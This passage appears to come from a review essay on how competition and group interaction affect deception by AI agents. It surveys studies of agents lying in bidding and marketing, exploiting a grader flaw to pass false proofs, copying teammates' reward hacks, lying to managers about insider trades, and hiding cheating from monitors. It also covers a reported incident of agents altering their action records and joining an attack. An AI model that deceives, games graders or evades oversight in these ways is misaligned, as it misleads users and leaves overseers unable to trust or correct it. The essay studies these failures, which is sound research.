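The majority learned to share information and vote together, which also worked against the new opponent. The hidden players' gains disappeared against a new opponent, so they had probably learned to exploit the habits of one particular model, though He and colleagues tried only one new opponent. The selfish agent that misled a fixed team similarly lost its advantage when the team adapted.

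Training also changed how the hidden players lied. The share of their statements that accused someone they knew to be innocent rose from 22% to 34%, while the share containing a known falsehood fell from 13% to 8%. An accusation is harder to disprove than a false statement of fact. He et al. saw a similar shift outside the games, in conversations where an assistant had a reason to hide bad news. After longer training, the assistant falsified information in 31% of conversations, down from 47%, but gave evasive or partial answers in 45%, up from 27%, while the share of truthful answers barely changed.

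Other projects report conflicting results on which side gains more. In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72% as a single model trained by playing every role in Werewolf. Werewolves that survived to the end had posed as a particular kind of villager in 59% of cases, compared with 35% of those eliminated earlier. This doesn't prove that the pose helped them survive, since a werewolf that lives longer has more chances to try it. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports the opposite for one team's agents in the game Mafia. Better reasoning instructions and lessons drawn from self-play raised the villagers' win rate from 16% to 60%, while the mafia's stayed between 88% and 96%, which left little room for improvement.

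Detection can also get worse even if agents don't get better at lying. Huang and Xiao had groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents play Mafia for up to 60 generations. After each game, every agent rewrote its private strategy notes for the next one.

When all the players wrote their statements at the same time, 91% of citizens in the first game said they were citizens, but only 30% of the mafia did. Not making the claim was therefore suspicious, and the first day's vote picked a mafia member three times as often as chance would predict. The share of citizens making the claim fell to 21% by the second and third generations and later settled at 13%. First-day votes then became only slightly better than chance. The mafia could have protected themselves by claiming to be citizens, but they almost never did so after the first few games, so more frequent lying can't explain the change.

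Citizens who announced their role were more likely to die that night, which may be why the habit disappeared. Giving up the habit seems to have hurt the group. In a separate test with 16 players, citizens whose groups started with blank notes won 31 of 40 games. Groups using notes from the sixtieth generation were worse at finding the mafia, and the difference was clear for five of the six sets of notes. These agents adapted by writing advice to themselves, and the advice was not selected for whether it led to wins, so training on results might have preserved the useful habit.

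## Language models competing for customers and audiences

A firm bidding for a contract can win by telling the truth, unlike a werewolf in the game Werewolf. Two studies put language models in roughly the firm's position. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents compete for clients' business. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to write messages preferred by simulated shoppers, voters and social media users. In both studies, false claims mostly became more common after the models adapted. Ying and colleagues go further and conclude that competition makes deception emerge spontaneously as an evolutionarily stable strategy.

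### The Bidding Arena

The Bidding Arena consists of 50 scenarios in which two agents bid for a job. Each bidder has a private profile listing its real skills, costs and limits. In one scenario, the owner of a clothing brand wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. A junior developer would charge as little as $3,500 but needs 21 days. A senior developer could finish in 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Both can bid honestly, but neither can truthfully promise to meet both the deadline and the budget.

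The client sees only what the bidders say and picks a winner. An auditor, who also sees the private profiles, then counts the false claims but does not affect the result. GPT-4o played both client and auditor, and six newer models took turns as bidders. In some runs, the instructions allowed bidders to misrepresent themselves if that helped them win. In others, the instructions were only to highlight their strengths and persuade the client.

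An agent adapts by editing its own instructions, while the underlying model stays the same.

1. It bids, then learns whether it won and what the client thought.
2. It writes an analysis of why it won or lost.
3. It rewrites its instructions in light of that analysis and uses them in later bids.

In the neutral version, the agent can change its approach in any way. In the honesty-guided version, it is told not to lie, because getting caught would ruin its reputation. In the deception-guided version, it is told that strict truthfulness is a disadvantage and that ethics come second to winning. Only one of the two bidders adapts, and it rewrites its instructions only once.

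The table shows the neutral results for bidders that had no explicit permission to lie.

| Model | Contracts won, before and after | Sessions with a false claim, before and after | False claims per session, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8%, 44% | 88%, 94% | 3.62, 3.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4%, 20% | 84%, 92% | 3.02, 3.42 |
| Kimi K2 | 2%, 32% | 88%, 92% | 3.54, 3.78 |
| GPT-5 | 6%, 48% | 94%, 98% | 3.46, 3.92 |
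| Grok 4 | 10%, 40% | 86%, 90% | 3.26, 3.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4%, 36% | 90%, 96% | 3.06, 3.54 |

The largest rise came with permission to lie, when Qwen's win rate went from 12% to 56%.

### Did the deception emerge?

These agents were already lying before they adapted. Every model made at least one false claim in more than 80% of its first sessions, even without permission to lie, so adaptation can't have created the behaviour, though it may have strengthened it.

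It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from lying. Without permission to lie, the average win rate rose from about 6% to 37%, while the number of false claims per session rose by about 10%. The average share of messages in a session that contained a false claim rose from 48% to 63%. But when Qwen had permission to lie, its false claims fell slightly, from 3.88 to 3.82 per session, while its win rate more than quadrupled. Its lies may have become more persuasive, or it may have learned to answer the client's requirements more directly. Removing the false claims from the later bids and asking the client to choose again would help separate these explanations.

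The starting win rates are puzzling too. The client has to name one of two bidders, so their win rates should add up to 100%. They do in the experiments where bidders debate each other, but in the one-message contests that supply the starting figures, they add up to less than 20%. Ying and colleagues don't explain this. Two equally good bidders should each win half the time, and only Qwen, with permission to lie, did better than that after adapting. The jump from 12% to 56% may therefore be due as much to the odd starting rate as to the new strategy.

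The debates provide better evidence that lying helped. In 11 of 14 pairings, the bidder that made more false claims also won contracts more often. This doesn't prove that the false claims caused the wins, because a more capable model might both win more often and make more claims of every kind.

### What the guided versions add

Ying and colleagues compared the three versions using three models and ten scenarios, always with permission to lie. With honesty guidance, Gemini won every contract, which doesn't fit well with the paper's subtitle, *When Agents Evolve, Deception Wins*. But the agents given this guidance still made false claims. These appeared in only about 40% of their messages, yet Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 of them per session, compared with about 3.7 in the neutral version. Ying and colleagues attribute the higher number to the extra rhetorical effort needed to be honest,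 although they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims. The honesty guidance also forbade the lies that the agents' other instructions permitted. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well an honest bidder would do.

The same problem affects the test of whether strategies transfer to new tasks. Each agent adapted in one scenario and then bid in nine others. Agents that hadn't adapted won 11% to 22% of the new contracts. Deception-guided Gemini and Qwen won all of them, while honesty-guided Qwen won 67%. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is a general skill and that honesty has to fit each situation. Promising whatever the client asks for probably transfers easily, because it requires no knowledge of the job. But the gap between 100% and 67% is only three of the nine tasks, and honesty-guided Qwen still won at least three times as often as agents that hadn't adapted.

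The agents' written reflections show that many of the false claims were deliberate. In the neutral version, Gemini explicitly chose deception in 80% of turns and Qwen in 60%. When asked afterwards, agents in the neutral and honesty-guided versions admitted to every message the auditor considered deceptive. In the deception-guided version, Gemini and Qwen did not admit to about 30% of such messages.

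Some agents also justified what they had done. Gemini called a lie about its budget a necessary strategic move, Qwen said it was following instructions to win, and Kimi described its misleading statements as bluffing, an accepted practice in bargaining. Ying and colleagues interpret these answers as rationalisation and the missed admissions as self-deception, which reads a lot into them. Qwen's explanation was largely accurate, since its instructions did permit deception, and an agent that has just been told to mislead might not classify a permitted tactic as misconduct. Kimi's excuse resembles Carson's argument about hardened negotiators, except that nobody had told the client to expect bluffs.

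### What evolutionary stability would require

The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy in 1973. A strategy is stable if, once almost everyone uses it, a rare alternative can't do better and spread. Let E(A, B) be the average payoff from using strategy A against a rival using B. Then A is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative B, either

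E(A, A) > E(B, A)

or

E(A, A) = E(B, A) and E(A, B) > E(B, B)

The second condition covers newcomers that do equally well against the established strategy. They still can't spread if they do worse when they meet one another.

Suppose bidders either lie or tell the truth, and a liar beats an honest rival with probability w. Two bidders of the same kind each win half the time.

| Bidder | Against a liar | Against an honest rival |
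|---|---|---|
| Liar | 1/2 | w |
| Honest | 1 − w | 1/2 |

When almost everyone lies, a liar wins half its contests and an honest newcomer wins 1 − w of them, where w is the chance that a liar beats an honest rival. Lying is therefore stable if w is above 1/2, and by the same reasoning honesty is stable if w is below 1/2. If the client is so trusting that w is 0.9, an honest newcomer wins only one contract in ten. If the client learns to spot implausible deadlines and w drops to 0.3, the newcomer wins seven in ten and honesty spreads.

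The Bidding Arena doesn't measure w, because hardly any of its bidders were honest. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring it. Four language models acting as buyers were shown an honest listing and a copy with invented features added. The most sceptical buyer, Gemma 3, chose the padded listing 80% of the time when it had one invented feature, and more often when it had several. Llama 3.3 chose the padded listing almost every time. With buyers like these, w is at least 0.8 and lying would be stable in this simple model.

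That gives the claim about stability some support, but only for buyers who can't check a listing and never find out what they bought. The client in the Bidding Arena is in a similar position. Its instructions are to consider whether each bidder explicitly promised to meet the requirements and sounded reliable. It never sees the finished website, so it can't learn that work promised in 14 days took 21.

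GPT-4o acted as both client and auditor, so a quirk of the model could also affect both who wins and which claims count as lies. This is unlikely to explain the results, because human reviewers who checked 50 sessions agreed with its choice of winner 96% of the time and mostly agreed about which messages were deceptive. But the reviewers judged winners by the same criteria as GPT-4o, also without seeing whether anyone delivered what they promised.

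To show that a strategy is stable, researchers would need a population of bidders in which successful strategies spread over many rounds. They could start with nearly all liars and add a few honest bidders, then do the reverse, and see which group grows. They would also have to test partly honest strategies, such as lying only about deadlines, because a stable strategy must resist every alternative. One rewrite by one bidder can show that the bidder moved toward a strategy, but not that the strategy would last.

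### Moloch's Bargain

El and Zou changed the models themselves instead of their instructions. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. The instructions for each task told the model to stay faithful to the source material.

GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. For each product, candidate or article, the model to be trained wrote two drafts, and each character commented on both and chose one. The researchers then trained the model in one of two ways.

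- In rejection fine-tuning, they discarded the losing draft and trained the model to reproduce the winner, along with the reasoning it had written beforehand.
- In text feedback, they also trained the model to predict the audience's comments, which might teach it which parts of a draft worked.

Training with text feedback minimises

−log π(m | a) − Σ_i log π(t_i | a, both drafts)

Here, a is the source material, m is the winning draft with its reasoning, t_i is the comment from audience member i, and π is the probability the model assigns to a piece of text. Training on the first term alone is rejection fine-tuning.

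GPT-4o then checked for problems in messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. The table's two win rates are for rejection fine-tuning and text feedback, each against the original model, so 50% would mean no improvement.

| Problem | Model | Win rates after training | Messages with the problem, original model | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
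| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.1%, 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 56.3%, 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections: invented figures | Qwen | 52.4%, 53.0% | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Elections: invented figures | Llama | 54.2%, 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Elections: populist language | Qwen | 52.4%, 53.0% | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| Elections: populist language | Llama | 54.2%, 54.9% | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
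| Social media: invented figures | Qwen | 55.4%, 57.5% | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Social media: invented figures | Llama | 52.8%, 52.4% | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | Qwen | 55.4%, 57.5% | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | Llama | 52.8%, 52.4% | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

The abstract in the programme of the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these numbers are on different scales and come from different training methods. The 6.3% means that Llama won 56.3% of comparisons, 6.3 percentage points above an even split. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or about three more in every thousand. Rejection fine-tuning produced the 6.3-point gain, along with a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation. Text feedback produced the 14.0%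 rise, along with a 5.9-point gain in sales.

For elections, El and Zou report a 4.9% gain in votes alongside 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, but the gain came from Llama and both increases came from Qwen. The social media figures all come from Qwen trained with text feedback. It gained 7.5 points, while its posts encouraging unsafe acts rose by 16.3% and those with invented figures rose by 188.6%, nearly tripling from a starting rate of only 1.66%. Llama's invented figures fell by 14.7% with one training method and 28.9% with the other, even though its posts became more popular.

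The 14.0% figure is especially fragile. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times and found misrepresentation in 18, 26 and 26 of the original model's pitches and in 28, 26 and 26 of the trained model's, so two of the three checks showed no difference. Stronger evidence comes from a repeat of the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Llama's misrepresentation rate rose from 2.44% to 3.58% with text feedback, and every check of the trained model found more misrepresentation than any check of the original.

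Across both audiences, misrepresentation and populist language increased on average for both models and both methods, though some of the changes in misrepresentation were small compared with the variation between checks. The other problems changed less consistently. With the second audience, for example, invented figures in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

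Real people also preferred pitches from the version of Llama trained with text feedback, choosing them over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This shows that the training made the pitches more persuasive to people, but it doesn't show that dishonesty was the reason.

### Old habits and new lies

Whether competition taught these models to deceive depends partly on what counts as a lie. After training with text feedback, a model described a watch case as "soft and flexible silicone," although no material had been stated. In another example, a model changed the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80. The check for invented figures flags any number that isn't in the source, whether the model made it up to impress readers or miscopied it.

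Under the functional definition, it matters whether the false belief helped the message win. It sometimes seems not to have helped Qwen's sales pitches. Misrepresentation rose by about 57% with rejection fine-tuning, but the trained model won only 50.1% of comparisons, so the extra false claims brought almost no benefit. They may have been a side effect of training a model on its own writing.

A control group would help settle this. El and Zou compared their trained models with the originals, but they could also train a model on the same amount of text from randomly chosen drafts, with no competition. If misrepresentation rose as much, the audience's approval couldn't be the cause. Similarly, an agent in the Bidding Arena could rewrite its instructions after receiving random results. Any extra lying would then come from reflection itself, or from instructions that stress winning.

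The models' starting points also matter. Their pretraining data included huge amounts of advertising and political speech, so they could already make vague boasts about "high-quality materials". Further training may push different models toward a similar rate of invention. Across both models and both audiences, the share of social media posts with invented figures ranged from 1.7% to 7.8% before training and from 4.8% to 5.7% after text feedback. With only four cases, this could be a coincidence, but it would explain why Qwen got worse while Llama got better.

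A before-and-after comparison can still show whether competition makes a familiar lie more common. Moloch's Bargain is the better evidence of the two on this, because its models started with low rates of misrepresentation and were instructed to be truthful.

Neither study tests a full race to the bottom, in which each competitor's dishonesty forces the next to go further. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* traces the name to a 2014 essay by Scott Alexander about competitive traps of that kind. The rival drafts in El and Zou came from a single model that trained once, and the second bidder in the Bidding Arena never changed its strategy. In both studies, the persuaders also adapted to audiences that didn't learn.

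### When customers can respond

Several experiments have begun to let customers respond, mostly through complaints and ratings. In Yang and colleagues' simulated marketplace, merchants write product listings, and buyers who notice a false claim may complain. The platform can't check the claims itself, but it lowers a merchant's star rating when complaints exceed the number that an honest seller would get by mistake, and a lower rating means fewer sales.

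Telling merchants to be honest did little to stop fabrication, which stayed at rates between 63% and 80% under competitive pressure. Losing sales didn't help much either, until the merchants received a short note after each drop in their rating. The note told them to reconsider what might have caused the drop, without mentioning honesty. When merchants kept the lesson in memory, the share of their added claims that were false fell by about 60 percentage points in the two models that had lied most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. A generic note sent at the same times had almost no effect.

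An agent may therefore fail to adapt to punishment because it doesn't connect the punishment with its own lies. However, the customers in this experiment follow a formula for complaining, and Yang and colleagues leave the study of customers who learn for future work.

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had ten sellers and ten buyers trade for ten rounds. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, and both sides had a memory. A high-quality product cost $4 to make and sold for $8, while a low-quality one cost $2 and sold for $3. A seller who passed off a low-quality product as a high-quality one earned $6 instead of the $4 from selling a real high-quality one, and the buyer lost $4.

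With buyer ratings alone, about 46 of 357 sales (13%) were counterfeit. In a second version, sellers could guarantee a claim by putting up $8, which a buyer could win by paying $1 to prove the claim false. Counterfeits fell to 14 of 462 sales (3%). If buyers challenge a false guarantee with probability p, a dishonest seller earns $(6 − 8p) on average, which is less than the $4 from honest selling when p is above 1/4.

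Ratings did not affect sales in this market, because buyers had more money than there were goods to buy and every product sold. A seller could have earned up to $54 a round by selling only counterfeits, compared with $16 from honest high-quality goods. Yet the sellers cheated in only 13% of sales, even though they were told to maximise profit. This is evidence against the idea that language models reliably drift toward the most profitable deception. However, the sellers may not have realised how safe cheating was, because the same instructions warned that buyers might not buy everything.

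Lei and colleagues also work out what fully rational buyers would do. With ratings alone, these buyers would refuse anything advertised as high quality, and only cheap, honestly labelled goods would sell. With guarantees, they would buy high-quality products that came with a guarantee and challenge every false claim, so honest sellers of good products could stay in business.

*Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulates a market in which twelve sellers offer used cars to twelve buyers, who can refuse offers and rate the sellers. It reports that when 3 of the 12 sellers advertised bad cars as good ones, they took less than 5% of the revenue. When 9 did so, they still took only 10% to 17%. Honest sellers probably suffered too, because bids per step fell from about ten to six as buyers grew warier. The experiment included dishonest sellers by design, so it tests buyers' defences against deception, not whether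 competition makes sellers deceptive.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) comes closest to mutual training. It trained bargaining agents as sellers alone, buyers alone and both together, and measured their honesty and credulity. In one condition, training only the seller reduced the two sides' combined welfare by 0.14 on a normalised scale, while training both reduced it by 0.08. Part of the loss came from deals that no longer closed. Letting the buyer learn may have limited the damage, but we can't tell from welfare alone whether the sellers became more honest or the buyers became harder to fool.

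A fuller experiment could use the Bidding Arena with four groups: nobody adapts, only bidders adapt, only clients adapt, or both do. After each job, the client would find out what the winner delivered and update its strategy. A separate auditor would record the false claims and how often clients believed them. At the end, each side would face opponents it hadn't met, to show whether it had learned a general skill or just one opponent's habits.

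When a selfish agent misled a team of simulated explorers with false messages, it lost most of the benefit once the team re-adapted. Clients who learn should likewise stop paying for some promises. I expect lies about deadlines and prices to fade first, because a client soon notices a late website or a larger bill. False claims about code quality could last much longer, since many clients would never discover the truth.

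## Cheating that spread through groups of AI agents in 2026

The bidders and persuaders in those studies made more false claims after rewriting their instructions or retraining. In September 2026, Google DeepMind reported an experiment in which cheating spread through a group of AI agents in 27 minutes without retraining. The paper, *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, was written by six researchers, including Joel Leibo, the lead author of the 2019 paper on autocurricula. The researchers had only set out to see how a large group of agents collaborates, according to Constantin (2026) in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*.

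### Thirty-four false proofs

The group consisted of 100 agents running on the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro. They had to prove 71 mathematical conjectures, ranging from simple exercises to open problems, in a form that a computer could check. They could post on a public board, send one another private messages and read a shared library, to which the system added every submission that passed the automatic grader. The researchers forbade cheating and warned that any attempt would be detected and earn no credit, but only the grader enforced the rule.

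In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 problems honestly. Then one agent found a flaw in the grader that let a false proof pass. Other agents copied the method from the library and later also shared it in messages. Over the next 27 minutes, the group "solved" the remaining 34 problems. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) summarises how the researchers classified the agents.

| Group | Agents | What they did |
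|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Used the flaw despite the ban |
| Converts | 5 | Hesitated, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to use it, and reported it or protested |
| Unaware | 62 | Never learned of it |

Only 14% of the agents cheated, but most of the others did not know about the flaw. Of the 38 agents that knew, 14 (37%) used it. The categories overlap slightly, because some agents that took up the cheating also reported the flaw and suggested repairs.

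Some agents saw false proofs entering the library and correctly concluded that the threatened penalty was a bluff. Competition also played a part, because a problem left the pool as soon as someone solved it. An honest agent could lose all its work to a cheat that had put in a fraction of the effort. Several agents gave up on honest proofs after this happened to them repeatedly.

Anyone who relied on the grader would have believed that the agents had solved all 71 problems. But the agents hid very little from one another, since they could all read the false proofs in the library, so the experiment is better evidence of cheating than of agents deceiving one another. It was also a single run with no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the 14 agents would have found and used the flaw on their own.

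### Does seeing a cheat make agents cheat?

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. Most of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model.

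Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could open a record showing their teammates' code and whether the system had accepted it. The table combines several experiments with the same model, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, plus a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
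| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, plus a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
| A cheat with no label, plus the same warning | 20% |

When an agent sees that the system accepted a teammate's cheat, it learns a method that works and gets a sign that the system permits it. Permission can increase cheating even without an example. When Vaid told lone agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and were not told this. Seeing the method also matters, because many agents copied cheats they knew the system had rejected.

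Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

Cheating also carried over to new problems, though not in every experiment. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the difference was smaller, at 39% compared with 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

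Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, found a much smaller average effect. They put 1,260 agents in teams of three and gave each agent a task with a faulty test. A scripted fourth member then posted a message or stayed silent. With a silent teammate, 62.9% of agents cheated. The rate was 66.2% when the teammate said it had cheated and that everyone did, and 55.7% when it said it had left the test failing and explained why.

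The average is small partly because most of the seven models had little room to change. Two Claude models never cheated, and GPT-5.6 Sol always did. DeepSeek V4 Pro, however, cheated 45.0% of the time with an honest teammate, 78.3% with a silent one and 98.3% with a cheating one. The instructions may explain why so many agents cheated without any encouragement. Every agent was told that its last three attempts had failed and that its task counted as accepted once all the tests passed. The second statement resembles the sentence that made Vaid's lone agents cheat.

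Excuses for cheating also spread. Among agents that cheated, 13.7% described cheating as normal after hearing from the cheating teammate, compared with 3.4% when that teammate was silent. One DeepSeek agent told its user that it was following the team's established practice.

Both studies found large differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in either study, and in Vaid's experiment it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. This may not hold for other versions or tasks. Hu and colleagues, whom Vaid cites, found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

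### Insider trading by teams

Agents can also become less honest in a group even when none of them sets an example of cheating. *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of three in a simulated investment firm. Public information suggests holding a company's shares, but an insider reveals that a merger is coming. The agent must decide whether to trade, report its reasons to a manager, and answer when the manager asks whether it knew about the merger beforehand.

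In a team, one agent gathers information, another recommends a strategy, and a third makes the decision and writes the report. The researchers tested seven models, all older than those in the DeepMind experiment, with four sets of instructions that ranged from acting lawfully to pursuing profit even if that required deception. They combined each set with five kinds of pressure, such as a threat to shut down the firm or a high risk of getting caught. They ran every combination 100 times, for a total of 14,000 runs with single agents and 14,000 with teams.

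| Outcome | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the inside information | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Misreported the reason, as a share of runs with such a trade | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept up the deception when questioned, as a share of runs with a false report | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Did all three, as a share of all runs | 31.0% | 62.2% |

The last row is the product of the three above it. If teams had traded more often but had been exactly as honest as single agents afterwards, the final figure would have been

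0.682 × 0.908 × 0.965 = 59.8%

More than 90% of the difference comes from teams making more wrongful trades, because agents that made one nearly always lied about it, with or without teammates.

The gap was widest when the firm's survival was at stake and the instructions told agents to act lawfully and refuse to use inside information. In that condition, single agents made the trade in 10% of runs and teams in 91%. One possible reason is that the third agent received a recommendation from a colleague instead of proposing the trade itself. Testing a single agent in all three roles, one after another, would help show whether the gap depends on working with other agents or only on how the task is divided.

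This result differs from the spread of a cheat because the team members worked toward the same goal and started every run afresh, without learning tricks from earlier successes. Training on general examples of honesty, none of which involved insider trading, reduced sustained deception by teams from 62% to 30% of runs. A further training stage guided by a smaller honest model reduced it to 15%.

### The July incident

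Agents also tried to conceal cheating in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately came to share an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about ways to cheat, and about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake. Agents also tried to alter the records of their actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. They expected a check on how they had obtained their answers, but as METR understands it, OpenAI had no such check in place. The exact figures are uncertain because METR had to leave much of the analysis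 to AI agents that were often unreliable.

### Copying and escalation

In all these cases, agents behaved less honestly because of other agents, but none of the cases shows an autocurriculum, in which learning agents keep setting one another new challenges. Neither the DeepMind agents' network weights nor the grader changed during the run. Clark describes one exploit spreading to more and more agents, with no defence that forced the cheats to become cleverer. This is social transmission, in which agents pick up a behaviour from other agents.

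The cheats took problems that honest agents were working on, so one agent's discovery did change the task facing the others, which is how an autocurriculum begins. But the five converts responded by adopting a method already in the library. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, by contrast, the hiders started locking ramps away because the seekers had learned to use them, and the seekers then needed a new way in.

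Copying spreads the same trick to more agents, while escalation through rivalry changes the trick because the old one has stopped working. The July attempts to alter records look more like escalation, since they were meant to defeat a check. But the agents had imagined the check, so the attempts could have continued without anyone improving the defences.

Arms races and copying also call for different remedies. In an arms race, rejecting a trick removes the reason to use it, at least until someone finds a variation. Among agents that copy, even a rejected cheat can spread if others can see it, as Vaid's experiments show. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop this. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026) reports that in a simulated group under attack, letting agents see misconduct and failures of oversight increased the group's losses.

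### The agents that objected

The 24 whistleblowers in the DeepMind experiment came closest to countering the cheating. One filed bug reports, demanded disqualifications and refused to prove anything more until the organisers restored fair conditions. Another complained on the public board. The whistleblowers failed to stop the cheating because nobody monitored the complaints channel, and the agents could not dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise its sender.

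The warnings also came too late, because the grader had already accepted the false proofs. Vaid's results suggest that warnings have much less effect after that. They can work well before the system accepts a cheat. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

It's harder to say why the DeepMind agents objected. They were competing for the same problems, so an agent that got a rival disqualified stood to gain. One objector wanted the organisers to strip the cheats of credit and reopen the problems. It also suspected that the exercise was a test of how AI systems behave, so its protest may not show what it would do if it believed nobody was watching.

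Other studies give mixed evidence on whether agents report one another. In the experiment by Ozer and colleagues, the Claude models mentioned the cheating teammate in 87% to 97% of their final reports, while the other models did so in 20% or fewer. But agents almost never challenged the cheat in the team chat, where other agents might have seen the challenge. Fortune (2026) describes research at Berkeley and Santa Cruz suggesting that AI agents may inflate another agent's performance review if they think a poor one could get that agent shut down. Better evidence may not be enough to deter offenders. In a simulated society described in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), certain proof made agents' reports count but didn't change the behaviour of the agent most inclined to offend.

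### What would start an arms race

An arms race would require the agents to keep what they learned and the grader to improve in response. Suppose DeepMind trained its next agents on every proof in the library. Of the 71 accepted submissions, 34 were false, so nearly half the examples would teach the agents to cheat. If the researchers then fixed the grader, the old trick would fail and training would favour any agent that found another. Repeating this would produce a series of new exploits and defences. If other learning agents did the checking, this would be a full autocurriculum, because no person would be setting the next challenge.

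There is already evidence for part of this process. Vaid describes a 2025 study in which Bowen Baker, who led the hide-and-seek experiment, and colleagues penalised a model whenever a monitor spotted cheating in its written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention. Only the model was adapting, so the study showed just one step in a possible race between model and monitor.

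Published research could also carry lessons from one generation of models to the next. In *‘Oh my god!’: 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom* (Santos Paulo, 2026), Peta Masters of King's College London warns that papers about models feigning obedience show later models how to do it. The computer scientist David Duvenaud expects models to be better at hiding what they have done within 6 to 12 months. That could happen just because models become more capable, so it wouldn't by itself be evidence of an arms race. Stronger evidence would be agents adopting a new way to hide their behavior only after a particular check had exposed the old one.

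The DeepMind run could also supply training material for the defenders. The objectors had reported the flaw and proposed repairs to the grader. A developer who used their reports to clean up the library would have 37 honest proofs to train on and 34 labelled examples of what a better grader should reject.

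## Does training agents together favour deception or honesty?

An arms race between cheating agents and improving graders would be a form of multi-agent training, in which agents learn by interacting with one another. Researchers disagree about whether multi-agent training would make advanced AI more deceptive than other training methods.

### The argument from human evolution

In *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argues that multi-agent training could be one of the most dangerous ways to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Ngo thinks all eight claims are worth investigating but doesn't believe they are all true as stated. The argument about deception follows.

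1. Dealing with other humans drove the evolution of human intelligence, and autocurricula have already trained systems such as AlphaGo. Developers may therefore use multi-agent training to build AGI.
2. Humans deceive, manipulate and seek power, plausibly because they had to compete with one another.
3. An AGI that learned by competing might acquire the same traits. One trained only to answer questions or do other limited tasks would probably be safer.
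4. Designers would find these traits hard to prevent. Most safety methods rely on a well-chosen reward, but agents that train together learn many things the reward doesn't mention, just as humans developed language although evolution selected only for passing on genes. Later training on real tasks might not override motives that formed earlier.

One commenter replied that honesty also evolved among competing humans, so multi-agent training might select for honesty too. Another thought that honesty evolved because groups benefited when members could make believable commitments or when lying hurt the liar. This commenter expected deception to be rewarded when an AI trains alone with human graders, because it faces no such pressure, and to win among multiple AIs too unless something selected for the good of the group.

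The biologist J. B. S. Haldane's account of altruism, which the commenter quoted, shows what such selection requires. If a rare gene makes people rescue drowning children at a one-in-ten risk of drowning themselves, a rescuer's sibling has an even chance of carrying it, so rescuing siblings saves five copies for each one lost. Rescuing strangers, who rarely carry the gene, does nothing to spread it.

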